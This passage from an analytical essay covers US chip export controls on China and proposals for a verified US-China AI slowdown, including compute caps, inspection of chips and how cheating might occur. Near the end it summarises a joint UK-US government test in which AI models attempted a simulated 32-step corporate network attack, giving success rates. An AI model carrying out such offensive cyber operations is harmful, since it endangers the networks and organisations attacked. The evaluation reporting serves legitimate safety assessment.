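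The rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December, and these forecasts come from anonymous sources. A company that is running late may also prefer to blame Washington, just as utilities had reasons to blame events outside their control. The rule can't have contributed much to Z.ai's missed date in November, because it took effect that month. The 12-month interval is a forecast for a case in which Moonshot loses all its foreign computing, but Moonshot has already rented more in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips.

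Over time, the controls may make China less dependent on American technology. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, say the restrictions limit access to chips for now but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own production. China has done this before with reactors, whose costs fell mainly because Chinese factories replaced foreign suppliers. But leading chips are harder to make than reactor parts, and people close to Moonshot don't think domestic supply can fill the gap.

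Controls also affect how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead. In the formula L/k, halving the speed at which Chinese companies can advance on their own doubles that time, from one year to two for a six-month lead. Lifland lists slowing China among the things to try if negotiations fail.

### Proposals for a joint limit

A year or two is much less than the many years of slower progress Lifland wants. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement with China could gain years and potentially decades.

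Its own proposal, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, joined by the other major powers, that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, says the companies should be transparent about everything except the models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

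Verification depends mostly on chips. Technicians would modify data centers so that the hardware could run finished models but not train new ones, which the project calls inference-only retrofitting. Devices on the cables between chips could help inspectors check what the chips were doing. Without this preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because the other could not quickly tell permitted work from forbidden training.

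The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, but people could still use existing models. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors monitor. By the same arithmetic as before, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years or more to perform 10^24 operations.

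MIRI would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A compute limit weakens without such a ban. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit after

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

AI research is far harder to inspect than a data center, since a few people can test an idea on modest hardware. MIRI accepts that progress in AI could make its plan less effective and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

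The obvious objection to both plans is that one side could cheat, as the Soviet Union did on the biological weapons ban. Neither side could be sure that the other had no hidden chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". But a large cluster is harder to hide than a biological laboratory because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Missing a few hundred chips would also do less damage than missing a whole data center, because a secret program with so few chips would move slowly and give the other side time to notice.

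An agreement could also end badly, with both countries suddenly racing ahead on the chips they had accumulated. *AI 2040* therefore includes a mechanism called "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to prevent this. A deal until 2040 would need to last 14 years. Heninger notes that ordinary institutions have sustained global pauses of about 50 years, though he admits there is much less evidence for anything lasting 1,000.

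Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, and would start with limits on companies in democracies. Lifland wants an early American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would end it only if China seemed determined to race, and would then proceed as slowly as possible.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither the US nor the Chinese government had agreed to limit the training of frontier models by early December 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models despite expressing concern about the risks.

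US policy is to stay ahead, and the November chip rule serves that aim. When *AI 2040* came out, the administration had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, according to Axios. The plan's proposed slowdown also faced a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published it knowing that officials would probably not adopt it.

Beijing has more control over its companies. Since 2023 China has required developers to assess and register chatbots before offering them to the public, mostly to control what the chatbots say, and in 2025 it proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. Neither limits how capable a model may become. Because the government already registers models, it could impose such a limit quickly if it wanted one. But it is trying to reduce its dependence on American chips, and American export controls give it little reason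 to trust an American offer.

The United States and China have managed a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A limit on AI training would require far more of both countries, because the 2024 statement provided for no inspections and neither leader gave up a commercial or military advantage by making it.

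### Electricity and military power

Coal and gas could make the same electricity as nuclear plants, and no country has lost a war because it lacked nuclear power stations. Governments could therefore let a civilian nuclear industry decline without fearing that rivals would gain a military advantage.

The US Navy kept launching nuclear submarines through the decades when American utilities ordered no new reactors, because nuclear power gave its submarines an advantage that oil could not.

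Officials have reasons to treat AI as a military technology. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by the British and American governments in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while two American models did so six and seven times.

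A government that believed frontier AI could decide a conflict might accept limits on commercial AI but quietly exempt its own armed forces. Its rivals would expect this, and military data centers would be the hardest for inspectors to enter.
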